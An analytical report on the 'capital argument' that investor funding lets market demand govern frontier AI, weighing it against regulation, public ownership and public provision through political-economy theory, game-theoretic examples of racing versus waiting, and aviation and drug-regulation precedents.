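# Capital, markets and public control of frontier AI

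## The argument and the terms it uses

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence at a given time, and also the work of building it. That work takes enormous amounts of computing power, which companies pay for with money from investors, lenders and customers. Some people conclude that market demand will inevitably determine what these companies build, how fast they build it and with what safeguards, whatever governments want. In this report, "the capital argument" means this reasoning, and "market demand" means what customers will pay for and what investors and lenders will therefore finance. Some opponents reply that law can direct privately funded companies. Others reply that the public can own a share of these companies or build its own AI. Some people who agree that markets determine these things also welcome it.

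### Frontier systems, their costs and their builders

A "general-purpose" system can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing software and operating a computer. Its core is a model, which contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first feed a model huge quantities of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on large fleets of specialised chips. They then refine the result, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Inference means running a trained model, such as when a chatbot composes an itinerary for someone planning a trip.

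Compute is the processing power of the chips used to train and run AI models. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents. One unit is the processing power of a single H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Developers need compute for training, for inference and for experiments to decide what to train next. They pay for training before the model brings in any revenue, while the cost of inference grows with the number of people using the model. Many recent models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which increases the compute each answer needs.

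Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets, which here means chips, the buildings that house them and the power supply. The company that spends it is often not the one that trains the model. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. They rent capacity, largely from cloud-computing companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. A developer therefore depends on capital from its suppliers' shareholders and lenders as well as from its own shareholders.

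Few organisations work at this level. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers five of the top developers: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI leaders founded in 2021 and which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta Superintelligence Labs, part of the company that owns Facebook; and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of the rocket company SpaceX. None of the five is a university or government laboratory. Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI's capability index, with Chinese models some months behind on average. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that an advisory commission wrote for the US Congress, notes that China leads in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them.

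### The five premises

In its full form the capital argument runs as follows.

1. Frontier AI needs compute on a vast scale.
2. The cost exceeds what gifts or ordinary public research budgets supply.
3. Those who do supply the money expect a return.
4. Developers must therefore build what sells, at the pace their rivals set.
5. Governments that depend on this investment hesitate to obstruct it.

Public control here means a political community's power to set the direction, pace or safeguards of AI. The conclusion is that this power is narrow.

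The premise about compute rests on the view that AI improves mainly through scale. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* attributes most of the progress to developers training systems with more compute, power and data. The premise covers only the frontier. A hospital or ministry that is content with a smaller model, or with last year's, needs far less compute, so the capital argument applies less strongly to it.

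The premise about cost compares two kinds of budget. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) likened the cost of building a single large model to the annual operating budget of an entire university. Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 was almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In the whole of fiscal year 2025, the US federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into AI research outside defence, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a note from the Washington think tank CSIS. The word "ordinary" matters in this premise because a state can raise extraordinary sums when it decides to. Parker, Miller and Levaunt (2025), in *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?*, treat the question of who will pay as open. Some of the people whose views they report want governments to pool national and global resources,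 and others expect private companies to manage alone.

OpenAI has stated the premise about returns. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and later took in investors under a structure that capped their profits. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, the company wrote that it once again had to raise more than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning ordinary shares without unusual limits. Fortune (2024) explained that the company had to win over investors who might have stayed away because of the structure and the cap. A lender wants repayment with interest, a shareholder wants the company to grow in value, and a customer wants a product worth the price. The premise requires only that most of them expect something in return.

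The fourth premise combines a claim about content (developers build what sells) with a claim about pace (they move as fast as their rivals). Both claims rest on a loop described in Marciniak's *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). Access to compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure. A developer that drops out of the loop for a while has less to spend on its next model and risks falling further behind. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) attributes a rush to market to this competition, in which companies expect the winner to take nearly everything. Developers depend on expectations as well as sales. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls the frontier laboratories commercially fragile because their investment runs far ahead of their earnings and they need the market's continued confidence.

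The fourth premise does not follow from the third, despite the word "therefore". An investor who expects a return will not accept permanent losses, but many products could bring a return, some of them slowly. Getting from "investors want a return" to "developers must build this, now" requires two further assumptions, that customers will leave a slower company and that investors will not wait for it. How far these hold may vary by developer, since a division of a very profitable company can draw on its parent's earnings while a laboratory that depends on repeated funding rounds cannot.

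Without the fifth premise, the other four would show only that companies follow demand when nobody stops them. That is true of most industries, including ones that governments regulate heavily. The fifth premise explains why governments would hold back. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes a choice between regulating too little, which may expose citizens to risk, and regulating too much, which may limit innovation or drive it elsewhere. Political scientists use the term structural power for the influence that business has over governments because jobs, growth and tax revenue depend on its investment, even if it never lobbies.

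RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* reaches a similar conclusion from different premises. It casts doubt on whether governments alone can manage the risks of advanced AI in time, partly because technical progress outpaces policy and regulation. This slowness would be a problem even for a government with no economic stake in AI. Faster procedures might fix it, but they would not address a government's fear of losing investment.

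### A laboratory with a profitable model

Suppose a laboratory has finished training a model that its customers are waiting to buy. Late tests show that the model gives more help to cybercriminals than anyone expected. The safety staff ask for six months to fix this, and the directors have to decide whether to agree.

The directors look first at their commitments. The laboratory has reserved compute for the model after this one, and it must pay the rent whether or not this one goes on sale (premise 1). Charitable donations and research grants would cover only a small part of that rent (premise 2). The investors who cover the rest relied on a forecast that this model would be earning revenue by the spring, and the laboratory will need more money from them before the end of the year (premise 3). A rival is about to release a comparable model, and business customers who rebuild their software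 around it may not come back (premise 4). The directors might welcome a government order making every company wait, but the ministers who could give it are counting on the data centres now under construction and worry that the work would move abroad (premise 5).

The delay is possible throughout the story. The directors can choose it and accept lost sales and more expensive capital, the investors can agree to wait, and the ministers can order it and accept the risk to investment. According to the capital argument, all of them will usually decline, each for an understandable reason, and the model will go on sale in the spring.

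### What a market can shape, and three routes to public control

The delay in the example concerns the pace of development and the safeguards on a product, but not what the laboratory builds. Demand can shape all three, and it may influence some more than others.

What companies build includes the tasks they train models for and the habits they train into them. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) gives the example of flattery, in which developers train models to please users with praise and a show of competence when they could have trained them to serve users' interests. The essay also describes a hypothetical AI assistant for doctors, which could give each doctor more time with patients or let the practice's managers dismiss four doctors and give the fifth all of their patients. The technology permits either use, and market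 incentives determine which one happens. Demand also affects which questions anyone investigates. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that organisations that command the compute "also command the agenda of what is built and evaluated".

Pace covers how soon a developer starts training its next model, how large it makes the model and how long it waits before release. Safeguards cover testing before release, filters that block dangerous requests, security for the model's parameters and monitoring after release. Customers will pay for some safeguards, since a company that buys an AI system wants it to follow instructions and not leak the company's files. They have less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers, such as the victims of the computer criminals in the example. A market could therefore supply too little protection for strangers even if it supplies plenty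 for buyers.

A political community that wants a different result has three routes open to it. They meet the capital argument at different premises.

Rules leave the companies in private hands but require or forbid certain conduct. A law may require tests before release, make developers liable for harm or forbid certain uses. It may also govern what AI development consumes, such as chips, electricity, land and data centres, which is called input regulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that the first stage of training is particularly sensitive to policies on access to compute because it uses so much compute. If a rule binds every competitor, a company that obeys loses no ground to the others, which weakens the pressure described in the fourth premise. The obstacle to rules is the fifth premise, that governments are reluctant to impose them.

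Public ownership gives the public some or all of a company's shares, along with any votes those shares carry. A public owner could relax the third premise by accepting lower or slower returns, although private investors in the same company might not accept them. Nonprofit control differs from public ownership because a charity that governs an AI company may pursue a public purpose, but voters cannot replace its directors.

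Public provision means that a government pays for the work itself. It may buy compute and allocate it to researchers (public compute), or have models built that public bodies own or govern (public AI). This route addresses the second premise, that ordinary public budgets are too small, by proposing a larger budget. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024) compares a public option to public roads and the postal service, which set a standard that private services have to beat. The essay combines provision with rules, advocating a public option as a counterbalance to corporate AI alongside stronger democratic institutions to govern all AI.

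Actual projects may mix the routes in other ways. IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* collected forecasts about a possible government-led project. It considered a consortium, a private contractor, a government laboratory, a nationalised company and a private company compelled by law. The last three correspond roughly to provision, ownership and rules. Under a consortium or a contract, private firms would do much of the work, while the government set the goal and paid for some of the work.

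The routes also do not specify who "the public" is. A ministry or an army can control AI without giving citizens much say. A brief from EfIP, a network of academic economists, calls for fuller democratic control, in which the people AI affects have a say over its objectives.

### "Inescapably" and "strongly"

People who make the capital argument may mean either of two claims. The first, determination, is that the need for capital makes market demand decide the course of AI, so that no law, shareholding or public laboratory could change it. The second, constraint, is that the need for capital gives market demand a strong influence over that course, so that changing it is possible but expensive and seldom happens.

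The "must" in the fourth premise is conditional. A developer must build what sells if it wants both to stay at the frontier and to rely on private money, but it could give up either aim. Schneier on Security makes the related point that companies choose to retrain their models constantly or at the largest possible scale because of market incentives, not because the technology requires it. If the conclusion of the capital argument drops the condition, it claims more than the premises support.

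A defender can fairly reply that if the laboratory in the example gives up its place, its customers and investors will go to the rival, and the frontier will move on much as before. Every company may be free to leave the race while the race continues, so the freedom of each developer proves little about the industry. A government, by contrast, can bind all the companies in its territory at once, but it cannot bind those in other countries unless their governments agree or it controls something they need.

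The two readings need different evidence. One clear case in which a public authority changed the course of frontier AI against the pull of demand would refute "inescapably" but not "strongly", because a strong tendency allows exceptions. To judge "strongly", one has to ask what lifting each constraint would require people to give up, who would have to make that sacrifice and whether they have ever been willing to. To an outsider, a constraint that people have so far been unwilling to lift can look just like one that they cannot lift. The difference shows when circumstances change, for instance after a serious accident, when voters may accept a sacrifice that they refused the year before.

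## The case that the need for capital puts markets in charge

Defenders of the capital argument offer three explanations of how the need for money gives markets control over what companies and governments do. The first is cumulative advantage, in which a lead in compute pays for a bigger lead. The second is competition between developers, and the third is governments' dependence on private investment. The third is the oldest, and political scientists developed it in the 1970s and 1980s with chemical plants and car makers in mind.

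### How a lead in compute can grow

The loop from compute to better models, more customers and more compute depends on an unusual combination of high fixed costs and relatively low running costs. Marciniak points out that high fixed costs favour companies that can finance large projects from their own funds or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. The economist Anton Korinek writes in INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of his 2024 paper with Jai Vipra, that training a frontier model cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the time, while running it cost relatively little. The same model could serve many trades, from copyediting to medical diagnosis. A company with twice as many customers therefore needed to recover half as much of the training cost from each one.

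Korinek and Vipra also describe feedback effects that do not depend on money. Better models attract more users, whose data improve the models further. Users get used to one system and find it a nuisance to switch. A company can also use its best AI to speed up work on the next one, which might put it far ahead of its competitors.

Whether a lead grows depends on how strongly customers favour the better model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company spends $12 billion on compute and its rival spends $8 billion, and that both put all their revenue into the next round. If customers divide their money in proportion to compute spending, the lead stays at 1.5 to 1. If revenue instead follows the square of compute spending, the ratio becomes 2.25 in the next round and about 5 in the round after that. More generally, a spending ratio *r* becomes *r*^γ in the next round, where γ measures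 how sharply revenue responds to compute. The lead grows when γ is above 1 and shrinks when γ is below 1, which might happen if followers could learn cheaply from what the leader had done.

INET counted 14 companies whose models had passed the original GPT-4 by October 2024. OpenAI had released that model in March 2023, so followers could reach an old frontier within 19 months, but they had not necessarily caught up with OpenAI, which had updated its own models seven times in the meantime. Competition also kept prices so low that some observers thought the leading laboratories barely covered their variable costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which sellers of similar products undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of supplying one more unit.

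At that price nothing is left over for training, so outside investors have to pay for the next model. This contradicts the simple version of the loop, in which revenue pays for it. But it still supports the capital argument, because the company depends on investors who expect future demand to repay them.

If one company's lead kept growing until it had no serious rival, it could safely delay a product or turn customers away. Its managers would have more freedom than managers in a crowded market, and it would be wrong to say that the market was in charge. Cumulative advantage therefore supports the claim of market control only while the leading companies still have reason to fear one another.

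### Two companies deciding whether to wait

If the laboratory described earlier, whose safety staff want six months to stop a new model from helping cybercriminals, has a rival with the same problem, each company can wait or release its model now. The payoffs below are invented figures for each company's profit over the following year, in billions of dollars. Each company can spend that profit on its next model.

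| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 9 |
| A releases now | A earns 9, B earns 1 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If both companies wait, customers buy the safer models six months later. If both release now, criminals misuse both models, and lawsuits and lost trust reduce the companies' profits. If only one releases now, it takes most of the customers.

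Company A earns more by releasing, whatever B does. If B waits, A earns 9 by releasing and 6 by waiting. If B releases, A earns 4 by releasing and 1 by waiting. B's directors can make the same calculation, so both companies release and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A company that waits alone can lose staff as well as money. Its researchers have scarce skills and every rival wants to hire them. They have a reason to move to a company with more compute and a rising share price.

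The result depends on the payoffs, which rest on assumptions about customers. If buyers cared enough about the fix, a company that released alone might earn only 5, and one that waited alone might also earn 5, so waiting would be the better choice whatever the rival did. In the original game, a fine of more than 3 for early release would also make waiting the better choice. Both companies would then wait, so neither would pay the fine and each would earn 6 instead of 4.

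Repetition can also help the companies keep their understanding to wait. Suppose they face the same choice with every new model, and each threatens to stop waiting for good if the other releases early. A company that breaks the understanding earns 9 once and 4 in every later round, while a company that keeps it earns 6 every round. The threat works if each company values a dollar of profit in the next round at 60 cents or more today.

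Cumulative advantage can make this solution fail. If one early release gave a company a lasting lead worth 6 in every later round, it would lose nothing later by breaking the understanding, and however patient it was, it would not be better off waiting. The explanation from competition is therefore strongest when companies believe the present round may settle the contest. An agreement between two companies also does not bind a third that has not joined it.

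### Why governments hold back

A modest fine would solve the companies' problem, so the capital argument holds only if governments have a reason to hesitate to impose one. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave such a reason in "The Market as Prison" (1982), reprinted in Ferguson and Rogers's *The Political Economy*.

Lindblom starts from the observation that market societies leave some of their largest tasks, such as organising work and deciding where to invest, to business people. A government cannot order a business to expand, as it can order its own officials, so it has to offer inducements. A reform that lowers expected profit weakens the inducement to expand, so businesses invest less and employ fewer people, and voters punish the politicians in office. This can happen without anyone conspiring or intending harm, because a manager who cancels an expansion after hearing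 of a coming regulation is only being prudent.

Lindblom calls this an automatic punishment, because it follows from the reform without anyone deciding to inflict it. In his example, a chemical plant in his town smelled bad and irritated people's eyes, but town and state officials were reluctant to act because the plant might move to another state. Lindblom also thinks that merely suggesting reform can reduce employment.

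Lindblom's claim is weaker than his essay's title suggests. He writes that the market represses change without stopping it, that businesses often exaggerate what a rule will cost them, and that governments sometimes offset the burden with tax benefits or loan guarantees. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, reports the essay's larger conclusion that democratic states have arisen only alongside markets, yet no market society can become fully democratic. Farrelly sees this as a trade-off and argues that a society should go ahead with a reform when the likely benefits outweigh the likely punishment from the market.

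According to the introduction by Ferguson and Rogers, Lindblom expected the punishment to persist, perhaps in a milder form, even if the public owned the productive enterprises. This claim challenges some opponents of the capital argument. A publicly owned AI company that still had to sell its products in a market would face some of the same pressures as a private one.

The sociologist Fred Block had reached a similar view from Marxist premises in 1977, in an essay available from Jacobin as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. Block wanted to explain why governments generally serve investors' interests even though investors rarely agree on a political plan. He argued that "state managers", the people who run the government, need a reasonable level of economic activity because taxes, borrowing and their own popularity depend on it. Private investors largely determine that activity, which gives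 them a veto they never have to use consciously.

Block argues that investors respond to business confidence, the sum of many separate judgements about whether a country is a good place to make money. Business confidence is a crude measure, because it can fall in response to a reform that would help business in the long run and rise when a brutal regime restores order. Block thinks lobbying and campaign donations matter less than this background pressure.

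Block also asks how governments have grown so much if investors can veto reform. Part of the answer is popular pressure, which officials may welcome because new programmes enlarge their own powers. Officials then design the programmes to offend investors as little as possible. If the same holds for AI, governments will pass some rules, but those rules will have little effect on the pace of investment.

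The veto also sometimes fails. In a major war, governments control the movement of capital, military orders keep the economy busy, and a business that held back investment would look unpatriotic. In a deep depression, investment is already so low that the threat to withdraw it has little force. In a 2020 epilogue, Block gives the example of Franklin Roosevelt, who took the United States off the gold standard in 1933. In normal times this would have sent capital abroad, but investors could find no safer country.

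In *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, Duane Swank (1992) tested part of this theory on 16 rich democracies between 1965 and 1984. He found that low business investment went together with reductions in corporate taxes, as the theory predicts, and that the reductions were larger during economic crises. This seems to conflict with Block's claim that a slump frees governments from investors, although these crises were much milder than the depression of the 1930s. Governments may try harder to please investors in a moderate downturn and become free of them only when the economy collapses.

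### A tax in force and a tax in prospect

Both Marxist and mainstream economists have held that governments depend on investors in this way. Coram (1994), in *Structural Dependence*, describes their shared view that governments can redistribute only so much because they do not directly control investment and growth. *Social Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2025) distinguishes a weak version, in which governments cannot set wages and profits wherever they like, from a strong one, in which any attempt to raise labour's share above its market level sets off an investment strike and fails. The essay accepts the weak version as hardly disputable and says it rules out very little. The strong version corresponds to the word "inescapably" in the capital argument.

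In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to test whether the strong version follows from its own assumptions. They asked whether governments can steer an economy against the wishes of the people who own its productive wealth. They found that in this model, once suitable taxes and transfers are in place, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued private investment. However, investors who expect such a policy invest less before it takes effect.

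A small calculation shows how both halves can be true. An owner with $100 of profit can withdraw it now or reinvest it for a year at 10 per cent.

1. Without a tax, the owner chooses between $100 now and $110 next year.
2. Now suppose that a 30 per cent tax on withdrawn profit is already in force, and that reinvested profit is exempt until the owner withdraws it. The choice is between $70 now and $77 next year. The owner is poorer, but waiting still earns 10 per cent, so reinvestment is as attractive as before.
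3. Suppose instead that the tax will begin next year. The choice is between $100 now and $77 next year, and the owner takes the money out.

The tax is the same size in the second and third cases, but the timing differs. An owner who expects a tax can avoid it by withdrawing the profit first. Once the tax has begun, the owner can no longer do this, and the choice again looks like the one in the second case.

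Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995), in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, concluded that capital's ability to move abroad tightens the constraint only when investors expect taxes to rise, contrary to the common assumption that it would make even an established tax unworkable. In their analysis, a government with stable taxes and the right instruments can collect a good deal from uninvested profits whether or not capital can leave. In the example, if money sent abroad counts as withdrawn, the owner pays the 30 per cent when sending it and gains by leaving only if returns abroad are higher.

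### What this implies for AI rules announced in advance

AI companies buy chips and buildings that take years to pay for themselves, so a rule they expect in a few years can affect what they buy today. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and will earn $40 million a year for three years, for a profit of $20 million. If the company expects a new rule to halve the third year's earnings, the expected profit disappears and the company cancels the project. A parliament could therefore lose the investment by debating the rule for years, even if it never passes it.

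The details of a rule can reverse the effect. If the law exempts data centres that are already running, companies have a reason to build before the deadline. A testing requirement that covers only models released after a certain date gives developers a reason to release sooner, contrary to what its sponsors wanted.

A government can limit these effects by enforcing rules soon after announcing them. This is difficult in democracies, because legislatures debate in public and companies ask for time to comply. A promise not to tighten the rules later would also calm investors, but AI changes so quickly that such a promise would be hard to believe and perhaps unwise to keep.

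The model is also less reassuring about safety rules than about taxes. The tax in the example does not reduce investment because it exempts reinvested profit. A compulsory six-month test has no such exemption, and it lowers what each AI model earns even once everyone is used to it. Przeworski and Wallerstein's result therefore applies best to a levy on the profits that AI companies pay out to their owners. It shows that the public could take a large share of those profits without depriving the companies of investment, provided that governments could get through the period when companies expect the levy but it has not yet taken effect.

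A fall in AI investment is part of what people who want slower frontier AI development are seeking. They would still have to answer for the lost jobs and tax revenue, which are the losses politicians fear in Lindblom's and Block's accounts. The theory cannot settle how much governments now depend on AI investment, which is a factual question.

### Critics who apply the theory to AI

Researchers in the critical political economy of AI study who owns the technology and who gains from it. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff use Marx's categories to ask whether AI could become, like electricity, a general condition of production that every business relies on. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, argues that modern AI depends on the resources of a few large companies and that academic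 researchers' reliance on them threatens independent criticism. The institute has also treated control of compute as a source of power over the whole field. In *Dismantling AI Capitalism* (2022), Pieter Verdegem has a similar concern about concentration and proposes a commons as the alternative.

These critics argue that capital also brings influence without any threat to withdraw investment. Marciniak describes how cloud credits and industrial partnerships give universities tools they could not otherwise afford, but may also steer research towards topics that suit the provider's platform. Researchers may be formally free to examine a frontier model but lack the compute to check a company's claims about it.

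Marciniak calls a company's power "private governance" when its contracts and technical choices set conditions that other people can hardly negotiate. The danger is greatest when a service matters to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get those decisions effectively reviewed. Such a company need not follow demand very closely, because its customers cannot easily switch. This criticism supports the conclusion that public control is narrow, but it weakens the claim that markets narrow it.

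The critics' remedies can also conflict with the logic of the two-company game. INET recommends closer scrutiny of mergers and partnerships, common technical standards and public investment in compute, so that more developers can compete. But each new competitor makes a voluntary delay harder to keep, and INET accepts that safety may require some centralised control. Someone who worries mainly about private power has reason to want more developers, while someone more worried about the race might prefer a few under strict rules.

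In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) objects to saying that AI systems "decide" things, because it draws attention away from the organisations that build and use them. He wants the public to see AI as a tool that people direct and societies govern. The phrase "the market decides" calls for similar care, because directors and officials make the choices and remain responsible for them.

### Would states race without markets?

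One objection to the capital argument is that governments that feared one another would race to build powerful AI even if nobody could make money from it. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it built nuclear and biological weapons on a vast scale. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. In China today, the state sets priorities for AI and directs part of the investment.

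The two-company game can also represent two states competing for security instead of profits. Each state may still find that it does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does. Abolishing private investment would not change that. It would also remove a convenient solution, since a government can fine two companies within its borders, but no authority can do the same to two great powers. They would need a treaty and a way to check that both sides kept it.

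Defenders of the capital argument can reply that states have more mixed motives than companies. A company gains when AI lets it replace expensive workers. A government may gain growth and military strength, but it also has to deal with the people who lost their jobs, and it has more reason than a company to care about harm to strangers. Officials may also be less eager to buy large numbers of chips because they do not personally own the returns. States may have been capable of competing to build frontier models, but companies built today's models, and private investors paid for most of that competition.

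This reply is persuasive about the past few years but less so about the future. The Soviet weapons programmes show that a frightened government can set its mixed motives aside. The objection is therefore right that markets are not the only force that can drive frontier AI quickly. But it does little to show that citizens would have more control under a state-led effort, because a state in an arms race has its own reasons to hurry and to keep secrets from them.

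Rivalry between states could also change who controls AI companies. According to Jacobin's text of Block's essay, major wars are among the times when investors lose their veto. A rivalry intense enough to drive AI development without markets might therefore let governments direct the companies far more firmly than they do in peacetime. In a milder rivalry, pressure from investors and pressure from foreign competition would add up, because a minister who hesitates to delay a model for fear of losing investment would also fear helping a foreign rival. Telling the two pressures apart would require looking at cases where they conflict, such as a chip shortage in which paying customers and a defence ministry want the same compute.

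## The case that law can direct privately funded AI

Some opponents of the capital argument accept that private investors will pay for frontier AI and expect a return, but deny that this puts markets in charge. A company can profit only from what it may lawfully sell, so a legislature that changes the law also changes which products attract capital. Dave Karpf, a severe critic of the AI industry, writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the arc of any emerging technology "bends toward money", but also that regulation rewards some uses and punishes others.

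### Aeroplanes and medicines

Civil aviation needs a great deal of capital. A manufacturer spends billions of dollars on a new airliner before delivering the first one, and airlines buy or lease their fleets with money from shareholders and lenders. In the United States, no airline may carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The agency can also ground aircraft already in service. It grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, and kept it out of service for 20 months. Boeing lost billions of dollars, yet bond investors lent it $25 billion during the grounding.

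Investors tolerate this power partly because it helps sell tickets. Passengers cannot inspect an aircraft, and Fortune attributes their confidence to a history of safety improvements, some of which the industry may have made under pressure from litigation and regulators. Aviation companies lobbied for federal regulation in the 1920s because they thought their business could not grow without it. The risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline is now below 1 in 98 million, according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025).

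Pharmaceutical companies and their investors pay for most trials of new drugs and recover the money from patients, insurers and public health systems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to let a company sell a drug, demand another trial or later withdraw its approval. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process. Investors wait because patents keep copies off the market for some years after approval, and approval persuades doctors to prescribe the drug and insurers to pay for it.

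These industries show that dependence on private capital does not by itself put an industry beyond strict law. Defenders of the capital argument therefore have to explain why AI is different. One good reason is that AI models go out of date quickly. An airliner sells for decades and a patent protects a drug, but a model that spends a year in review may come out behind its rivals' newer ones. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, predicts long queues at what he calls "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replies that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. This suggests that competition can survive regulation, but it doesn't address the problem of delay, because a restaurant does not go out of date while it waits for an inspection.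 A workable AI review would probably have to take weeks rather than a year.

Aviation failures are also easier to see and to insure than AI failures. A crash has a time, a place and a limited number of victims, and insurers can use long records to price the risk. If a model helped someone design a biological weapon, investigators might never learn of its part in the attack, and the damage could exceed any insurer's funds. Safety is harder to define for AI. Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* notes that aviation defines safety in physical terms and that what counts as safe depends on the application, while a general-purpose model has thousands of applications.

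Drug regulation is the better precedent for hidden harm. In the late 1950s and early 1960s the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and doctors took years to identify the cause. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to supply stronger evidence before selling a drug. The precedent has limits, because nobody can run a trial of a biological attack the way a drug company can test a medicine on people like its future patients.

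Aviation's rules also grew out of its accidents. Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* says about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation since powered flight began. If the worst AI accidents could be far larger than a plane crash, regulators cannot learn from accidents in the same way. They also have less time. *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, in Transformer, criticised Amodei's earlier preference for starting with transparency laws, because he expected powerful AI within a year or two.

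Supporters of regulation can reply that AI regulators need not repeat the century of learning, because they could copy aviation's anonymous reporting system, which lets staff describe a near miss without fear of punishment. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for giving regulators the power to approve frontier models, but advises governments to take several preparatory steps first.

### The two companies under a common rule

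In the two-company game, both companies released a dangerous model immediately and earned $4 billion each, although each would have earned $6 billion if both had waited to fix it. Suppose a law now requires the fix and sets an $8 billion fine for early release, and inspectors catch half of all violations. The expected fine is $4 billion, which leaves these payoffs in billions of dollars.

| | B waits | B releases now |
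|---|---|---|
| A waits | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 5 |
| A releases now | A earns 5, B earns 1 | A earns 0, B earns 0 |

Each company now earns more by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and neither loses customers to its rival by being careful. The rule depends on enforcement. If inspectors caught only a quarter of violations, the expected fine would fall to $2 billion and both companies would release early again.

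The law raises each company's profit from 4 to 6, so it should attract investment, and it gives the companies a selfish reason to ask for it. Lindblom's automatic punishment, in which businesses invest less after a reform, starts when expected profit falls, so this law would not trigger it. In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, Kevin Frazier (2026) reads Amodei as reserving government action for such cases, where companies cannot solve a collective problem on their own.

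This result depends on who bears the harm. In the original game, lawsuits and lost trust reduced profits when both companies released early. If the criminals' victims could not trace the damage to either company, each company might earn 7 when both released early. The law would then reduce each company's profit by 1, giving both a reason to lobby against it. A common rule is therefore hardest to pass when it protects strangers, who need it most.

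Companies might hold back without any rule if a disaster would ruin them too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to advance while safety research moves at a steady pace. Whenever the leading company gets ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Suppose a year at full speed raises a company's profit by about 10 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 6 per cent, and safety research moves at half that speed.

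- If both companies race instead of keeping level with safety research, each one's profit grows about 2 percentage points a year faster. If the yearly risk of disaster is below 2 per cent, they cannot sustain restraint.
- If one company races while the other holds back, its profit grows about 5 points a year faster. If the yearly risk is above 5 per cent, mutual restraint can last even when each company hides its progress.
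- Between 2 and 5 per cent, restraint can last only if each company would soon find out that the other had sped up.

In the middle range, a law could help by requiring companies to let outsiders see their unreleased AI models, even if it set no speed limit. But mutual restraint is never guaranteed in this version of the model, because two companies that expect each other to race will still race. The companies also count only their own losses, so a danger that falls mostly on other people will not slow them.

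*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares voluntary restraint with a common rule for three laboratories developing AI, from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each laboratory gains from arriving first but bears only part of the added danger. When they race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. When a common rule limits how much compute each may use for research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If only one laboratory adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly and the risk falls much less.

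These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but the comparison between rules is useful. Making every laboratory spend a quarter of its compute on safety, with no limit on speed, lowers the risk only to about 54 per cent. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it provides for audits but does not limit speed. The laboratories in Gan's model compete for a future prize and do not respond to present customers, so the model is useful for studying the pace of AI development but much less so for studying what companies build.

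### Rivals outside the law

A national law does not bind a third company, C, in a country that has no such law. Suppose C sells its model early. A and B earn 2 each if they wait, but would earn 3 each if they also released early. The law can still make A and B wait, but waiting now costs each of them 1, and investors have a reason to move their money to C. Sacks makes this objection about China, which he says will not adopt the same constraints.

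Legislators can reduce the loss by applying the rule to every model sold in their country, wherever its developer is based. Aviation authorities already treat foreign aircraft this way. C could then sell early only in other countries, and it would have a strong reason to comply if the legislators' market is large. The rule would not stop C from training a dangerous model for use at home, or stop its government from using one.

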